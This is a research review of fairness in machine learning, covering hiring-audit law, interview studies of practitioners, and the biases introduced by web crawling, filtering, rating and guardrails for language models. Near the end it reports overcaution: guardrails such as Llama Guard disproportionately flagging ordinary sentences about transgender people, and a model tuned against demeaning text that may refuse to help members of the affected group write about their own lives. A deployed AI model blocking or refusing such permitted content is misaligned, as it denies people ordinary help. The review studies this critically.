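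Like demographic parity, the impact ratio does not use labels, so false labels cannot distort it. But Local Law 144 does not require the auditor to examine how the tool's developer defined a good employee or where the training data came from. The summary must explain the source of the data used in the audit, which may be entirely different from the training data. An employer could therefore comply with the law through the kind of statistical check that NIST considered insufficient.

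Few employers have published even the ratios. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. An outsider cannot tell whether the rest broke the law or were exempt, because the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

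Federal agencies have meanwhile turned against disparate impact, the legal idea behind the ratio. In April 2025 President Trump ordered them to stop enforcing disparate-impact rules as far as the law allows. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission told its staff to close by the end of September any pending complaints that rested only on disparate impact. In December the Justice Department repealed its disparate-impact regulations for organisations that receive federal funds.

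However, an executive order cannot repeal a statute, and Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991. Rejected applicants can still sue an employer themselves, and a published impact ratio could help them decide whether to try. That risk gives employers a reason to conclude that Local Law 144 does not cover their tools.

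## 2018 to 2026: what practitioners say and do

Datasheets, audits and the AI Act create work for practitioners, the people who build, buy, test or govern machine-learning systems in companies and public bodies. Since 2018, researchers have used interviews, surveys and workshops to ask hundreds of practitioners how they deal with fairness. The researchers did not test the products, so their findings concern what practitioners say they do.

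### More data before a new model

For *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues interviewed 35 people from 25 product teams at 10 major companies, then surveyed 267 people online. The interviewees worked on products such as chatbots, web search, speech recognition and automated essay scoring. Many said their teams usually looked to the training data before the model when they wanted to make a product fairer.

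The survey supports this, but its percentages are easy to misread because respondents skipped questions that did not apply to them.

| Question | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does your team consider fairness when it collects or selects data? | The 65% whose teams had some control over data | 58% said yes |
| What has your team tried in order to fix a fairness problem? | The 21% whose teams had tried to fix one | 73% had collected more training data, the most common answer |
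| Has your team found possible fairness problems in its products? | The 63% who got this question | 49% said yes |
| Does your team have fairness metrics or targets? | The 26% who got this question | 23% called this a "very" or "extremely" accurate description |
| How much does your team prioritise fairness? | Respondents overall | 21% said "a lot" or "a great deal", 36% "not at all" |

The figure of 73% therefore represents about 41 people. Among respondents whose teams had found no problems, 80% suspected that some might exist undetected.

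The sociotechnical critique describes the research literature better than it describes these product teams. Selbst and colleagues had objected to a method that takes features and labels as given, and Holstein and colleagues agreed that most fairness research treats the dataset as fixed. But many of the teams could change their data, and some already did.

Practitioners can collect more data without asking how the data were produced. "Collecting more training data" could mean finding people whom the dataset had left out or buying another batch of flawed labels. In Suresh and Guttag's hiring example, more data did not help because the ratings themselves reflected prejudice.

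One team that Holstein and colleagues interviewed built software to score school essays and needed high-scoring essays by African American students, which were rare in its data. Finding them is expensive because someone has to score each essay to learn whether it is good. If one essay in 50 earns a top score, a random search for 100 such essays means paying people to score about 5,000. An engineer on the team wanted guidance on which schools to sample.

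The team also suspected that irrelevant features of an essay influenced the human scorers, whose marks served as labels. The engineer proposed a test using software, still hypothetical at the time, that would rewrite an essay in another group's style without changing its content. The team would then slip both versions into the scorers' pile. Different marks would reveal label bias that collecting more essays could not remove.

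Most interviewees had no process for collecting balanced or representative data. One software engineer described his team's practice as "almost like the wild west", and a data scientist said that the team used whatever data it could get. Teams also lacked the knowledge to correct gaps they had noticed. Customers complained that an image-captioning product misidentified major celebrities from some countries, but the developers could not easily add pictures of a Taiwanese star because none of them knew the star's face.

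Cost also affected the choice. A manager of one image-captioning product treated data collection as the normal starting point, while a developer on another called it a last resort. Teams mostly guessed how much more data they needed, and a developer might wait two weeks to find out that the guess was wrong.

Six years later, many practitioners still thought of data first. For *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025) interviewed 26 people whose projects spanned 23 countries. Twelve defined fairness at least partly by the quality and balance of the data, ten by how the model behaves and four as an ethical responsibility. When asked for an example of a fairness concern, 13 described a problem with data. One engineer in Ecuador had used a US dataset that did not match Ecuador's Black population, and the model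 kept making mistakes on Black people's faces.

Some of the other examples had little to do with discrimination. One researcher wrote a fairness requirement that a model should predict traffic equally consistently on all types of road. A data scientist worried that his data contained too few customers with incomes above $10 million. Another researcher said that a model trained on Covid-19 data was fair if its accuracy exceeded 80%. In such cases "fairness" means little more than good performance on every kind of input. The interviewers gave a definition and examples to people who were unfamiliar with the idea, which may have influenced some of the later, better-informed answers.

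### Why fair datasets are hard to build

Even people who set out to build a fair dataset struggle to do it. For *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets* (2024), Zhao, Scheuerman and colleagues interviewed 30 people from universities and companies who had each created at least one such dataset, mostly of images or text. The interviewees applied fairness to whom and what a dataset contains, how its creators treat and credit the people who work on it, and whether others can inspect and use it.

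Curators' difficulties begin with the categories. Medical data often record gender as binary, and some curators kept that scheme, although they disagreed with it, because they had no practical alternative. Others found that the places they most wanted to include had the least material online. One curator found plenty of images from India, Japan and the United States but few from the Middle East or Africa. Another spent two years downloading files by hand because the source did not allow automated collection.

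Finding the right people to label the data is also difficult. One curator offered medical experts $75 or $100 an hour to label X-rays and similar images and still had trouble recruiting them. Another wanted annotators with varied backgrounds and beliefs, but some countries may prohibit employers from asking about these. Companies that supply annotators may refuse to reveal who the annotators are or exactly what they earn. Without this information, a curator could not complete the parts of a datasheet or data statement that describe the annotators and their pay.

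Standard quality checks can then remove the diversity that the curator has paid for. Suppose ten annotators judge whether a message is offensive, and only three know its author's dialect. If those three call it harmless and the other seven call it offensive, a majority vote discards the three best-informed judgements. Academic reviewers may also take low agreement between annotators as a sign of poor data. This confuses reliability with validity, which Jacobs and Wallach test separately. Automatic filters cause similar losses. One curator described filters that removed African American vernacular because it did not look like standard English.

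Curators also have trouble proving that their work has succeeded. They usually show that a dataset is useful by comparing it with an established one, but a dataset built to fill a gap may have nothing comparable. After release, a dataset can become less balanced as web links break and images disappear. Its creators rarely know who uses it, since a citation may refer to the data or only to an idea in the accompanying paper.

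Several curators doubted that anyone would train a model on a small, carefully made dataset when researchers in the field favor large ones. Some made only test datasets, which can be smaller. This is a reasonable compromise, but a good test set only reveals a model's faults without changing its training data.

Working habits inside companies also favour models over data. *Fairness-in-the-Workflow* (Yan, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 11 engineers and researchers at seven large technology companies about recommender systems, which choose the products, posts or job advertisements that a person sees. All 11 spent more than half their time building and checking models, while separate data teams handled much of the data access and cleaning. The paper links this division of labour to the preference for "model work" over "data work" that Sambasivan and colleagues had documented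 earlier. The interviews date from 2022, so they do not describe current practice.

### How business goals define the problem

Before anyone collects data, someone has to decide what the system is for. *Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness* (Deng, Yildirim and colleagues, 2023) cites a finding by Passi and Barocas that fairness problems can start at this stage, when data scientists and business teams disagree about how to formulate the problem.

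For *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems* (2022), Madaio, Egede and colleagues worked with 33 practitioners from ten teams at three technology companies. They interviewed a member of each team, then led workshops in which seven of the teams planned a disaggregated evaluation, a test that measures a system's performance separately for each demographic group. The workshops let the researchers watch practitioners make choices as well as hear about past ones, but the teams did not carry out the evaluations they planned.

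The fraud-detection team's software flagged suspicious money transfers. Fraud specialists wanted it to be as strict as possible, while the business side did not want it to flag almost every client. One participant said the argument had nearly become "a literal fight". The team brought the two sides together and eventually reached a compromise on overall performance. Nobody had consulted the people whose legitimate transfers the system might block. When the team planned a fairness evaluation, it could not choose a metric without asking its customers, the companies that ran the transfer platforms. Its manager said the customer decides which metric is best.

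This is the formalism trap in a commercial setting, because the people a false positive would harm had no part in choosing the metric.

The teams identified far more groups than one evaluation could cover, and they disagreed about which to put first. They considered four criteria:

- How serious the harm would be. Most teams had no way to ask the people affected, so they had to guess. One scientist suggested multiplying the harm by the share of users in the group. If a severe problem rates 8 and affects 2% of users, it scores 16, while a mild problem that rates 1 and affects 40% scores 40. By that rule the mild problem comes first, and small groups tend to lose.
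- How easy the problem would be to study or fix. A team working on text prediction mentioned speakers of British English because it could improve their results quickly, though they are unlikely to get especially poor service.
- How much bad publicity it might bring. This could favour a marginalised group. One participant thought that failures for speakers of African American English would be both more harmful and more embarrassing for the company. But it also favours people who can make a complaint spread on social media.
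- How much the group matters to the business. Participants on almost every team said their companies ranked markets in tiers and released products in the most valuable ones first. A product manager pointed out that if the software makes people more productive, users in the lowest tier fall further behind while they wait.

Participants could see these problems. Several wanted to consult experts and members of the affected groups, but their companies usually involved only customers and users, often just to get feedback on a finished design. Madaio and colleagues had encouraged the teams to continue planning during the two to six weeks between the two workshop sessions, but none of the teams discussed the subject in that time. Participants had volunteered for the study and described the work as important, but had not found time for it. Interviews alone might not have revealed this.

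### Missing demographic data

Many teams lack the demographic data that fairness metrics require. For example, privacy law or school policy often forbids companies that make software for American schools to collect pupils' race or gender. In the survey by Holstein and colleagues, 70% of respondents who were asked said that tools for checking fairness without individual demographic data would be "very" or "extremely" useful.

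Some teams tried to use figures for a whole school or region instead. These can mislead even when they are accurate. Suppose 40% of a school's pupils are Hispanic, but only the gifted class uses the software, and 10% of that class is Hispanic. An auditor who relied on the school's figure would overestimate the share of the software's users who are Hispanic. One interviewee raised this problem and noted that a company may have no way of checking who uses its product.

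Another option is to guess people's demographics. A team working on automated hiring built a tool, the "SETHtimator", that estimated applicants' sex and ethnicity from their names and internet addresses, but decided not to use it because it was unreliable. Other interviewees worried that they would need to audit such a tool too.

A simple calculation shows why they were right to worry. Suppose a model is correct for 90% of group A and 70% of group B, the groups are the same size, and the guesses put 20% of each group in the other one. The people the tool assigns to A are then a mixture, and the model appears to be correct for

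0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 70% = 86%

of them. For B the figure is 74%. The gap appears to be 12 percentage points when it is really 20. This assumes that errors in guessing a person's group are unrelated to errors by the model. If the tool mostly misclassifies the people for whom the model also fails, the measured gap could be further from the truth.

The teams in workshops run by Madaio and colleagues faced a conflict between their companies' policies on protecting personal data and on promoting fairness. One participant said the team had no approved way to collect the data it needed. Several teams considered asking colleagues to volunteer their demographic details and writing samples. That would satisfy the privacy rules, but participants recognised that it would produce a dataset of people who write like the developers. A product meant for many languages would be tested largely in English.

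Asking users directly would give better data, but collecting it carries risks for them. Holstein and colleagues interviewed an engineer who was uneasy about singling people out for data collection based on their personal characteristics, even for their own benefit. Encryption can ensure that the data are used only for audits, but interviewees thought it would be just as hard to persuade schools, hospitals and policymakers to trust the encryption.

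### Where fairness work has become part of the job

In many companies, individuals worked on fairness before they had official support. Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations in late 2019 about "responsible AI", a term companies use for work on fairness, accountability and related concerns. Fifteen had official roles in this area, and the other 11 did the work in their own time. Fourteen of the 26 worked alone.

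Most practitioners described organisations that acted only under outside pressure, especially from the press. To get attention in meetings, some asked what would happen if ProPublica found out about a product. ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS had given them an argument to use with their managers. Several companies created full-time teams only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models about to go into use.

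A few organisations reviewed systems before launch, trained staff and shared responsibility among several teams. Some interviewees had responsible AI in their job descriptions, which mattered because people who volunteered for such work had trouble getting credit for it in their performance reviews.

By 2022, all 11 of the recommender-system practitioners interviewed by Yan and colleagues said their companies had a fairness team, though under various names. These teams did not have much power. They usually joined a project only once the model was running in online tests, and most of the 11 practitioners could decide for themselves whether to follow the team's advice. One said he would normally remove a feature if the fairness team asked, but anything requiring a lot of work would need a broader discussion. All 11 spent 10% of their time or less on fairness.

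Their dealings with company lawyers were different. Lawyers joined at the start, when a team requested data, and told it which features it could not use. The practitioners appreciated these clear answers. Earlier researchers had found that lawyers obstructed fairness work for fear that evidence of bias would create legal liability, but these 11 practitioners saw them as helpful. Lawyers can give clearer answers than fairness teams because they can simply forbid the use of a feature, whereas a fairness team may report a problem that nobody knows how to solve.

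Of the 26 people Boufaied and colleagues interviewed, a data science manager described the most complete process for addressing fairness. The manager's team used planning templates to make sure it discussed fairness, and recorded fairness requirements in the same software as its other tasks. It also reported results by gender, age and region in model cards, which are standard descriptions of a model's uses and performance. Four of the 26 treated fairness as a core value, and two of those four said they would extend a deadline for it.

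Some successful changes did not alter the model. An image-captioning system described by Holstein and colleagues kept labelling female doctors as nurses. The developers replaced both "doctor" and "nurse" with "healthcare professional", which made the captions less informative but prevented the insult. In the survey, 40% of respondents said they had tried similar strategies to limit the harm from mistakes. Selbst and colleagues had wanted developers to consider what people do with a system's output, and these teams did so for practical reasons.

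### Turning fairness into something a company already measures

Some practitioners attached fairness work to a procedure that had a budget or authority when fairness had neither. Deng and colleagues studied this through interviews and workshops with 23 people from 17 companies who had all worked on fairness with people in other roles.

A data scientist had written checklists to help product teams look for racial bias, but their company repeatedly declined to adopt them. Every team already had to complete a ten-question privacy assessment before launching a product, and the data scientist's group persuaded the privacy team to add questions about fairness to it. Nobody had to agree to a new form, and people from other teams began asking how they could help.

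The tactic brings the questions to every product team, but a team can answer them without changing anything. Privacy and fairness can also conflict, as they do over demographic data. The data scientist doubted that the arrangement would last and wanted managers to fund fairness work in its own right.

Managers used numbers for a similar purpose. One product manager scored models from 1 to 10 and gave low scores to those without a fairness analysis or an explanation of how they worked. Engineers disliked low scores, so they paid attention. Another manager used a fairness toolkit to calculate the disparity between groups because data scientists found a number easier to discuss than a description of harm. That manager admitted that the number was often an inaccurate measure of harm and left out much of the detail.

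Fairness toolkits calculate metrics quickly and give technical staff a shared vocabulary, but most are designed for a technical specialist working alone. In an earlier study of how practitioners use these toolkits, Deng and colleagues found that data scientists lacked an efficient way to incorporate the knowledge of subject experts. For example, a nurse who knows why a hospital's records are incomplete has nowhere in the software to record the reason.

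Some participants in the 2023 study filled this gap with meetings. One manager gathered the whole team to examine how the model could fail and what its false positives and false negatives would mean for users. A designer used a deck of cards with a hundred questions about values and ethics. These methods can bring up problems that no metric covers, but colleagues did not always see the point of repeating them. When another designer scheduled a second workshop, a data scientist asked if they hadn't already found the answer in the first one.

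One of the 11 recommender-system practitioners said that checklists did not always apply directly but helped him think through his reasons. The group made little use of published metrics and correction methods. They typically wrote more than five new metrics per project, partly because research methods are often designed for a few groups and their systems served thousands of groups. They also feared that an unfamiliar method would damage a live product. Half had trouble reusing colleagues' earlier metrics because nobody had documented them properly.

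Outside the largest companies, fairness metrics seem to be even rarer. Boufaied and colleagues interviewed 26 people, of whom only 3 reported using explicit fairness metrics, while 11 relied on ordinary measures such as accuracy. Overall accuracy can be high even when a model performs badly for one group. If a model is right for 90% of 900 people in one group and for 50% of 100 people in another, its overall accuracy is 86%, which would pass the Covid-19 researcher's test of 80%.

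Another of the 26 removed gender and city from a model and found that it became fairer. That may have been true in this case, but Kamiran and Calders had shown in 2011 that deleting the protected attribute does not reliably work.

### When fairness gives way

Boufaied and colleagues asked their 26 participants what happens when fairness conflicts with performance, ease of use or a deadline. Sixteen described projects in which fairness played no part in the decision. Six treated it as negotiable. One computer vision engineer, for example, would deliver on time and tell the supervisor or customer which fairness problems remained. When fairness conflicted with adding new features, 16 participants put the features first, and one researcher called fairness "a cherry on top of the cake".

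Some of this is resistance, as with the company that kept turning down the fairness checklists. In other cases people lacked the means to act. Eleven of the 26 had no technique for promoting fairness, and ten said that their organisations kept no official record of fairness requirements. A practitioner working on a recommender system said he sometimes agreed with the fairness team's criticism but could not solve the problem. Workshop participants told Madaio and colleagues that extra testing would require money to collect or label data, and one team had no budget for it.

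Fairness work can fall to the employees who care most about it. A machine-learning engineer interviewed by Deng and colleagues wrote a guide to fairness in her spare time, and it became standard training material for new employees. She often had to revise it to keep up with research, and team leaders tended to overlook this kind of work. As a woman of colour, she was uncomfortable lecturing everyone on why fairness should be a priority. Some people interviewed by Rakova and colleagues described stress related to the work, and several had left their organisations within a year, though the researchers did not establish why.

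Most of the recommender-system practitioners said that extra time for fairness could be helpful but were neutral about having it. One accepted that his company gained more from improving other measures. Studies can easily miss such people because researchers often recruit participants who already work on fairness. Holstein and colleagues sought out teams whose products had received press coverage for bias, and warned that their interviewees might be unusually motivated. Other contacts declined to take part because they feared bad publicity or revealing trade secrets. Zhao and colleagues spoke only to people who had tried to build a fair dataset.

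Boufaied and colleagues, by contrast, left fairness out of their recruitment messages, which may be one reason their interviewees gave it such low priority. Their participants also worked mostly in teams of 4 to 12 people, whereas each company in the recommender-system study served more than a billion customers a year. We therefore cannot tell from the difference between 2019 and 2025 whether companies had come to care less about fairness. Most of these researchers also studied mainly private companies, so their results are of little use for understanding welfare offices, courts or the police.

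The accounts agree more closely on what gets a team to act. The data science manager with the most complete process told Boufaied and colleagues that fairness lost priority unless someone explicitly framed it as a product requirement. An ML developer in the same study said his team had faced no trade-off because nobody had asked for fairness. The privacy assessment and the lawyers' instructions worked because no product could launch without the assessment and engineers could not ignore the instructions.

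## 2020 to 2026: fairness in models trained on web-scale data

A bank can find out who recorded a repayment and by what rule, but the developer of a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, cannot do this for every page of its training data. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection, most of it copied from the public web. The developer then trains it further, often by asking people to rate its answers and rewarding the kinds of answer they prefer.

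To examine data collection for a model trained on web-scale data, researchers have to find out who writes online, which pages crawlers (programs that copy websites) reach, which pages filters remove, and who rates the model's answers and under what instructions. The data have no single label such as "repaid", so most studies measure how much text by or about each group remains after a given stage.

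### Who writes online and what crawlers reach

Developers have often treated Wikipedia, books and popular news articles as examples of good writing. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) point out that few Wikipedia editors are women or live in rural areas. They also examined OpenWebText, a public recreation of the training data for OpenAI's GPT-2. It consists of pages that Reddit users linked to and voted for, and 71% of Reddit users were men in 2016. In OpenWebText, 1% of the websites supplied 75% of the documents.

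Books have a similar imbalance. *Fine-Tuned LLMs are "Time Capsules" for Tracking Societal Bias Through Books* (2025) analyses a collection that, for the 2000s, overlaps by 92% with Books3, a well-known training set. Most authors in the collection were white, and men outnumbered women, though by less in recent decades.

Much of the web text used to train models comes from Common Crawl, an organisation that regularly publishes copies of a large part of the web. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) studied C4, a collection of 365 million English documents from Common Crawl's April 2019 copy. Servers in the United States hosted 51.3% of a sample of its pages. India had only 3.4% as many pages as the United States, and Nigeria 0.03%, although both have tens of millions of English speakers. A server's location is only a rough guide to where a writer lives, since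 a Nigerian blogger may use an American host.

Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues (2026), in *FineWeb-CLaR*, tried to use web addresses to assign a country to each of the 30.9 billion documents in two newer collections, FineWeb and FineWeb-2. They succeeded for only 25.6%, and the amount of text varied more than a hundredfold between regions. Even their most confident labels often disagreed with the country declared in the page itself, so they treat the labels as weak evidence.

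An audit can also create an apparent gap by sampling too little of the data. In an earlier version of their work, which used about a fiftieth of the English text, the Caribbean seemed to be missing on every cultural topic they checked. The full collection had text about the Caribbean on all of those topics.

Website owners also decide what crawlers may copy. In *Consent in Crisis* (2024), Longpre and colleagues described a rapid decline in the web data open to AI developers. Each refusal changes the mix of writers in the available data before developers filter it.

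### What blocklists and quality filters remove

Raw web text contains a lot of spam, computer code and pornography. C4's cleaning process deleted every page that contained a word from a public list of "bad" words, originally compiled to keep a search engine from suggesting them.

Dodge and colleagues estimated the dialect of each document with a model trained on 60 million tweets and census data. The blocklist had removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in White-aligned English. Only 31% of a sample of deleted pages belonged to mainly sexual topics, while others dealt with medicine, science or law. Pages that mentioned sexual orientation were especially likely to be removed. When the researchers read 50 deleted pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", 22% and 36% respectively were neither offensive nor sexual.

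The blocklist accounts for only part of the shortage. African American English made up 0.07% of the finished C4, and restoring everything the list removed would raise its share to only about 0.11%. The rest must come from who writes online, which pages the crawler reached or C4's other filters, unless the dialect model, which was trained on tweets, misclassified web pages.

For GPT-3, released in 2020, OpenAI built a quality filter by training a classifier to distinguish Wikipedia, books and its own GPT-2 data from random web pages, then favoured pages that resembled the first group. Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt this filter from its published description, using OpenWebText in place of the GPT-2 data. They used it to score 910,000 articles from 1,410 US high school newspapers by their probability of being "high quality". They then matched most of the schools to census data and estimated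 how each local characteristic affected a school's average score.

Each characteristic had a modest effect, but the effects add up. A doubling of local home values raised the score by 1 percentage point, as did a 17-point rise in the share of adults with a degree. By these estimates, articles from a school in an entirely urban county where 60% of adults have degrees would score about 11 points higher than articles from a school in an entirely rural county where 20% do and homes cost a quarter as much. Still, all the characteristics together explained only 14% of the variation between schools, and an article's subject could matter more. Among opinion pieces, articles about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than articles about food.

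The filter's scores also matched other measures of quality poorly. News sites that fact-checkers rated reliable got scores similar to those of sites rated unreliable, and Pulitzer-winning poetry and plays scored lower than fan fiction.

Other filters do not always favour the powerful. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) collected 10.3 million websites whose creators describe themselves on an "about" page, and tested ten quality or English-language filters. One language filter was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page linked to Eastern Asia as one linked to Northern Europe, partly because pages that mix English with another language look less English. But the filters generally favoured individuals' pages over organisations' pages, even though organisations have more money for editors. The researchers found no significant link between a country's scores and its economic output.

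### Newer comparisons of filters

The direction of the effect depends on the kind of filter. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) ran seven filters on five samples from a 2024 copy of Common Crawl and counted mentions of people they could identify in Wikidata, a public database. Their "post-colonial" category includes minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans. The table shows the share of mentions that four of the filters removed. The last column is calculated from their counts.

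| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women | Women's share of what remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | – | 21.5% |
| The blocklist used for C4 | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% | 21.2% |
| Toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% | 21.4% |
| Quality filter based on Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% | 22.1% |
| Quality filter based on OpenWebText | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% | 24.7% |

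Stranisci and Hardmeier stress that the blocklist and the toxicity classifier removed mentions of women at a higher rate than mentions of men. But these two filters removed so little that women's share hardly changed. The quality filters removed far more and raised women's share. None of the filters came close to correcting the original imbalance of almost four men to one woman. The study covers only people notable enough for Wikidata, and some removals may be desirable. For instance, "pornographic actor" was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the harm filters deleted.

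A larger team including both researchers then looked at other identities in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026). They started with 72,659 sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged. The C4 blocklist had flagged 76.8% of the sentences that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender (not transgender) people. For a list of racist and misogynist slurs, the shares were 3.5% and 5.7%. Because the set contained only flagged sentences, these percentages are not estimates of the share of all writing about transgender people that a filter would delete.

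Developers have also begun to use existing language models to score the quality of web pages, a method described in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026). A higher benchmark score does not prove that a filter identifies good writing. According to *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025), classifiers like GPT-3's help mainly by discarding bad text, but the text they keep does not closely resemble their examples of good writing. The classifiers also pick up irrelevant features such as length.

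Filtering out toxic text can still make a model less biased. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) tested this on small models by removing every toxic sentence, about 3.4% of the training text. Measured bias fell significantly, and performance fell slightly. Removing the same number of harmless sentences hurt performance just as much but reduced bias less, so the improvement came from removing toxicity and not from having less text. Developers therefore have to weigh the reduction in bias against the loss of harmless writing by and about minorities.

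Rewriting the toxic sentences may not avoid this choice. When the same researchers had a larger language model do so, bias fell surprisingly little, possibly because the larger model introduced biases of its own. Synthetic text, which developers generate with a model to supplement web data, has a similar weakness. *BhashaKritika* (2025), which describes a synthetic collection for Indian languages, checked the collection's Hindi text for bias. On a word-association test where 0 means no bias, religious bias was 1.43 in web pages and 1.14 in textbook-style passages generated from them. Synthetic stories scored 1.58 for gender bias.

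### Who rates the answers, and what they are asked

After pretraining, a developer typically shows raters two answers to the same question and asks which is better. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The usual formula for the chance that a rater prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is

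P(1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

where r₁ and r₂ are the scores of the two answers. Each answer gets one score, whoever is asking.

Suppose 85% of raters from group X prefer answer 1, while 90% of raters from group Y prefer answer 2. If the developer recruits 80% of its raters from X, answer 1 wins 70% of comparisons (0.8 × 85% + 0.2 × 10%). The reward model scores it 0.85 higher than answer 2, and the language model learns to give answer 1 to everybody. With equal numbers from each group, answer 1 would win only 47.5% of comparisons, and the language model would learn to give answer 2 instead. No rater has made a mistake in either case, so checking individual ratings for errors would not reveal the problem.

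Toxicity ratings vary with the rater's background. Gururangan and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which Sap and colleagues examined Perspective API, a widely used toxicity detector. Its scores matched the attitudes of conservative, white, female annotators, who tended to see African American dialects as more toxic. Developers have used this detector to filter pretraining data, so one group's judgements can influence which text later models are trained on.

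The instructions given to annotators also matter. Stranisci and colleagues asked two linguistics students to judge 500 sentences by weighing the harm of keeping each one against the harm of removing it. The students would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that filters had flagged. They often valued practical information or a political viewpoint in sentences that a filter treated only as a risk. The students agreed with each other in 85% of cases, but two students cannot represent the public, and the researchers had deliberately chosen many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed.

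### Why group metrics fit poorly

*The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024) argues that even if a developer solved all these problems, the standard definitions of fairness would not work for certifying a general-purpose model as fair.

Group fairness metrics require a defined population and a defined decision. A court, for example, can compare false positive rates between groups of defendants in one county. But a chatbot answers people everywhere, and its training text is not a list of individuals from any particular population. Anthis and colleagues cite a proof that no nontrivial model can be fair across every population to which someone might apply it.

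Different uses also require different treatment of the same characteristic. A lender may want a model to ignore sex, while a doctor may need it to account for pregnancy, so removing information about sex for the lender would harm the doctor's patients. Developers also cannot cleanly delete such information from text, because models can infer a writer's age, location and gender from ordinary posts.

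Testing every use separately soon becomes unmanageable. With 20 uses, 10 populations and five yes-or-no characteristics, there are 20 × 10 × 2⁵ = 6,400 combinations to examine, and a real chatbot has far more than 20 uses.

Combining fair models does not guarantee a fair result either. Suppose an employer uses two tools that each satisfy demographic parity, approving 50 of 100 applicants from group A and 50 of 100 from group B, and hires only the applicants both tools approve. If the tools approve the same 50 people in A but agree on only 20 in B, the employer hires 50 from A and 20 from B, which violates demographic parity.

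Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that they did not develop their argument mathematically and that new definitions might avoid the problem. They also leave open how closely a model could satisfy existing metrics in practice. Their argument is strong against any claim that a model is fair in general, but much weaker against a narrower claim about, for example, one employer's use of a chatbot to screen résumés, where an auditor can compute the usual metrics. Anthis and colleagues themselves recommend testing specific uses.

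### Evaluation as social measurement

Most fairness tests of language models measure something simpler, such as whether a model associates an occupation with one sex. In the 2025 position paper *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues argue that the designers of such tests often go straight from a broad idea, such as stereotyping, to a set of test questions without defining exactly what they want to measure. The paper, which Jacobs also co-wrote, extends Jacobs and Wallach's work on measuring unobservable qualities.

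Their framework has four levels: the broad concept, a precise definition of it, the instruments that measure it, and the resulting measurements. The main example is text that demeans social groups. A team first chooses the groups and lists observable patterns, such as comparing a group to animals or to a disease. It then decides who will count the patterns. Linguists may spot them more reliably, members of the groups know from experience what demeans them, and crowdworkers cost less but may need more training. An output with two comparisons to animals and one to a disease scores 3.

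Writing down the definition lets people who cannot read code dispute it. A disabled person might object that the list omits calling disabled people "inspirational", an example from the researchers' own work. Others might object that adding up the counts treats every pattern as equally serious. The measurements can also do harm if a developer uses them to suppress demeaning text, because the model may then refuse to help members of the demeaned group write about their own lives.

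Wallach and colleagues concede that getting researchers to adopt the framework will take a lot of work. They offer reasons and examples but no experiment showing that it produces better evaluations.

A definition of fairness also can't help where no test exists. Al Ghussin and colleagues reviewed 277 tests of cultural knowledge, values and language. Of the 266 combinations of topic and world region they considered, 56 had web text but no test. For the Caribbean, 11 of 14 topics had no test.

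### Whether later training can repair the model

Developers can argue that web data need not be balanced, because later training and instructions can change a model's behavior. A 2023 study by Ganguli and colleagues, which Anthis and colleagues cite, provides some support. It achieved impressive results on bias and discrimination tests simply by instructing models to avoid harmful outputs. A single instruction can apply to many uses, whereas correcting the data for each one would be impractical. Anthis and colleagues hope that models may eventually determine what fairness requires in each context, but warn that a model could also reinforce its own blind spots.

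Reducing openly hostile output does not always reduce bias. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) argues that developers' safety measures have made openly hostile replies less likely but may worsen dialect bias, partly because filters leave models with less text in minority dialects. Hofmann and colleagues found in 2024 that models made racist associations from African American dialect alone. Training on human feedback had made the models less openly racist but had not removed these associations.

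Corrections can also go too far. In February 2024, Google's Gemini varied the race and gender of people in images even when users asked for historical European soldiers. Outsiders could not tell which part of the system caused this.

Many developers add a guardrail, a separate model that blocks harmful requests or answers. Stranisci and colleagues tested three guardrails on the sentences that filters had flagged. Meta's Llama Guard flagged 38.1% of those mentioning transgender people and 21.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. For Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, the figures were 68.3% and 43.6%. Both also flagged mentions of women more often than mentions of men. Guardrails can therefore suppress some of the same subjects that the filters already suppress.

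Later training is most convincing as a remedy for a specific behaviour that someone has noticed and can test for, such as the use of insults. It is less convincing for a dialect or region that the model has rarely encountered, because an instruction to be fair does not supply the missing text.

### What developers disclose

Outsiders can check these stages only if developers describe them. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and training data, published up to 2024, to see how developers filtered harmful content. Some developers, including Dolma's creators, published both their filters and their data. The reports on ten models, including GPT-4, DeepSeek-V3, Grok-2 and an early version of Anthropic's Claude, mentioned no filtering method. Google said it had filtered Gemini's data "based on our policies" but did not give enough detail for anyone to repeat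 the process.

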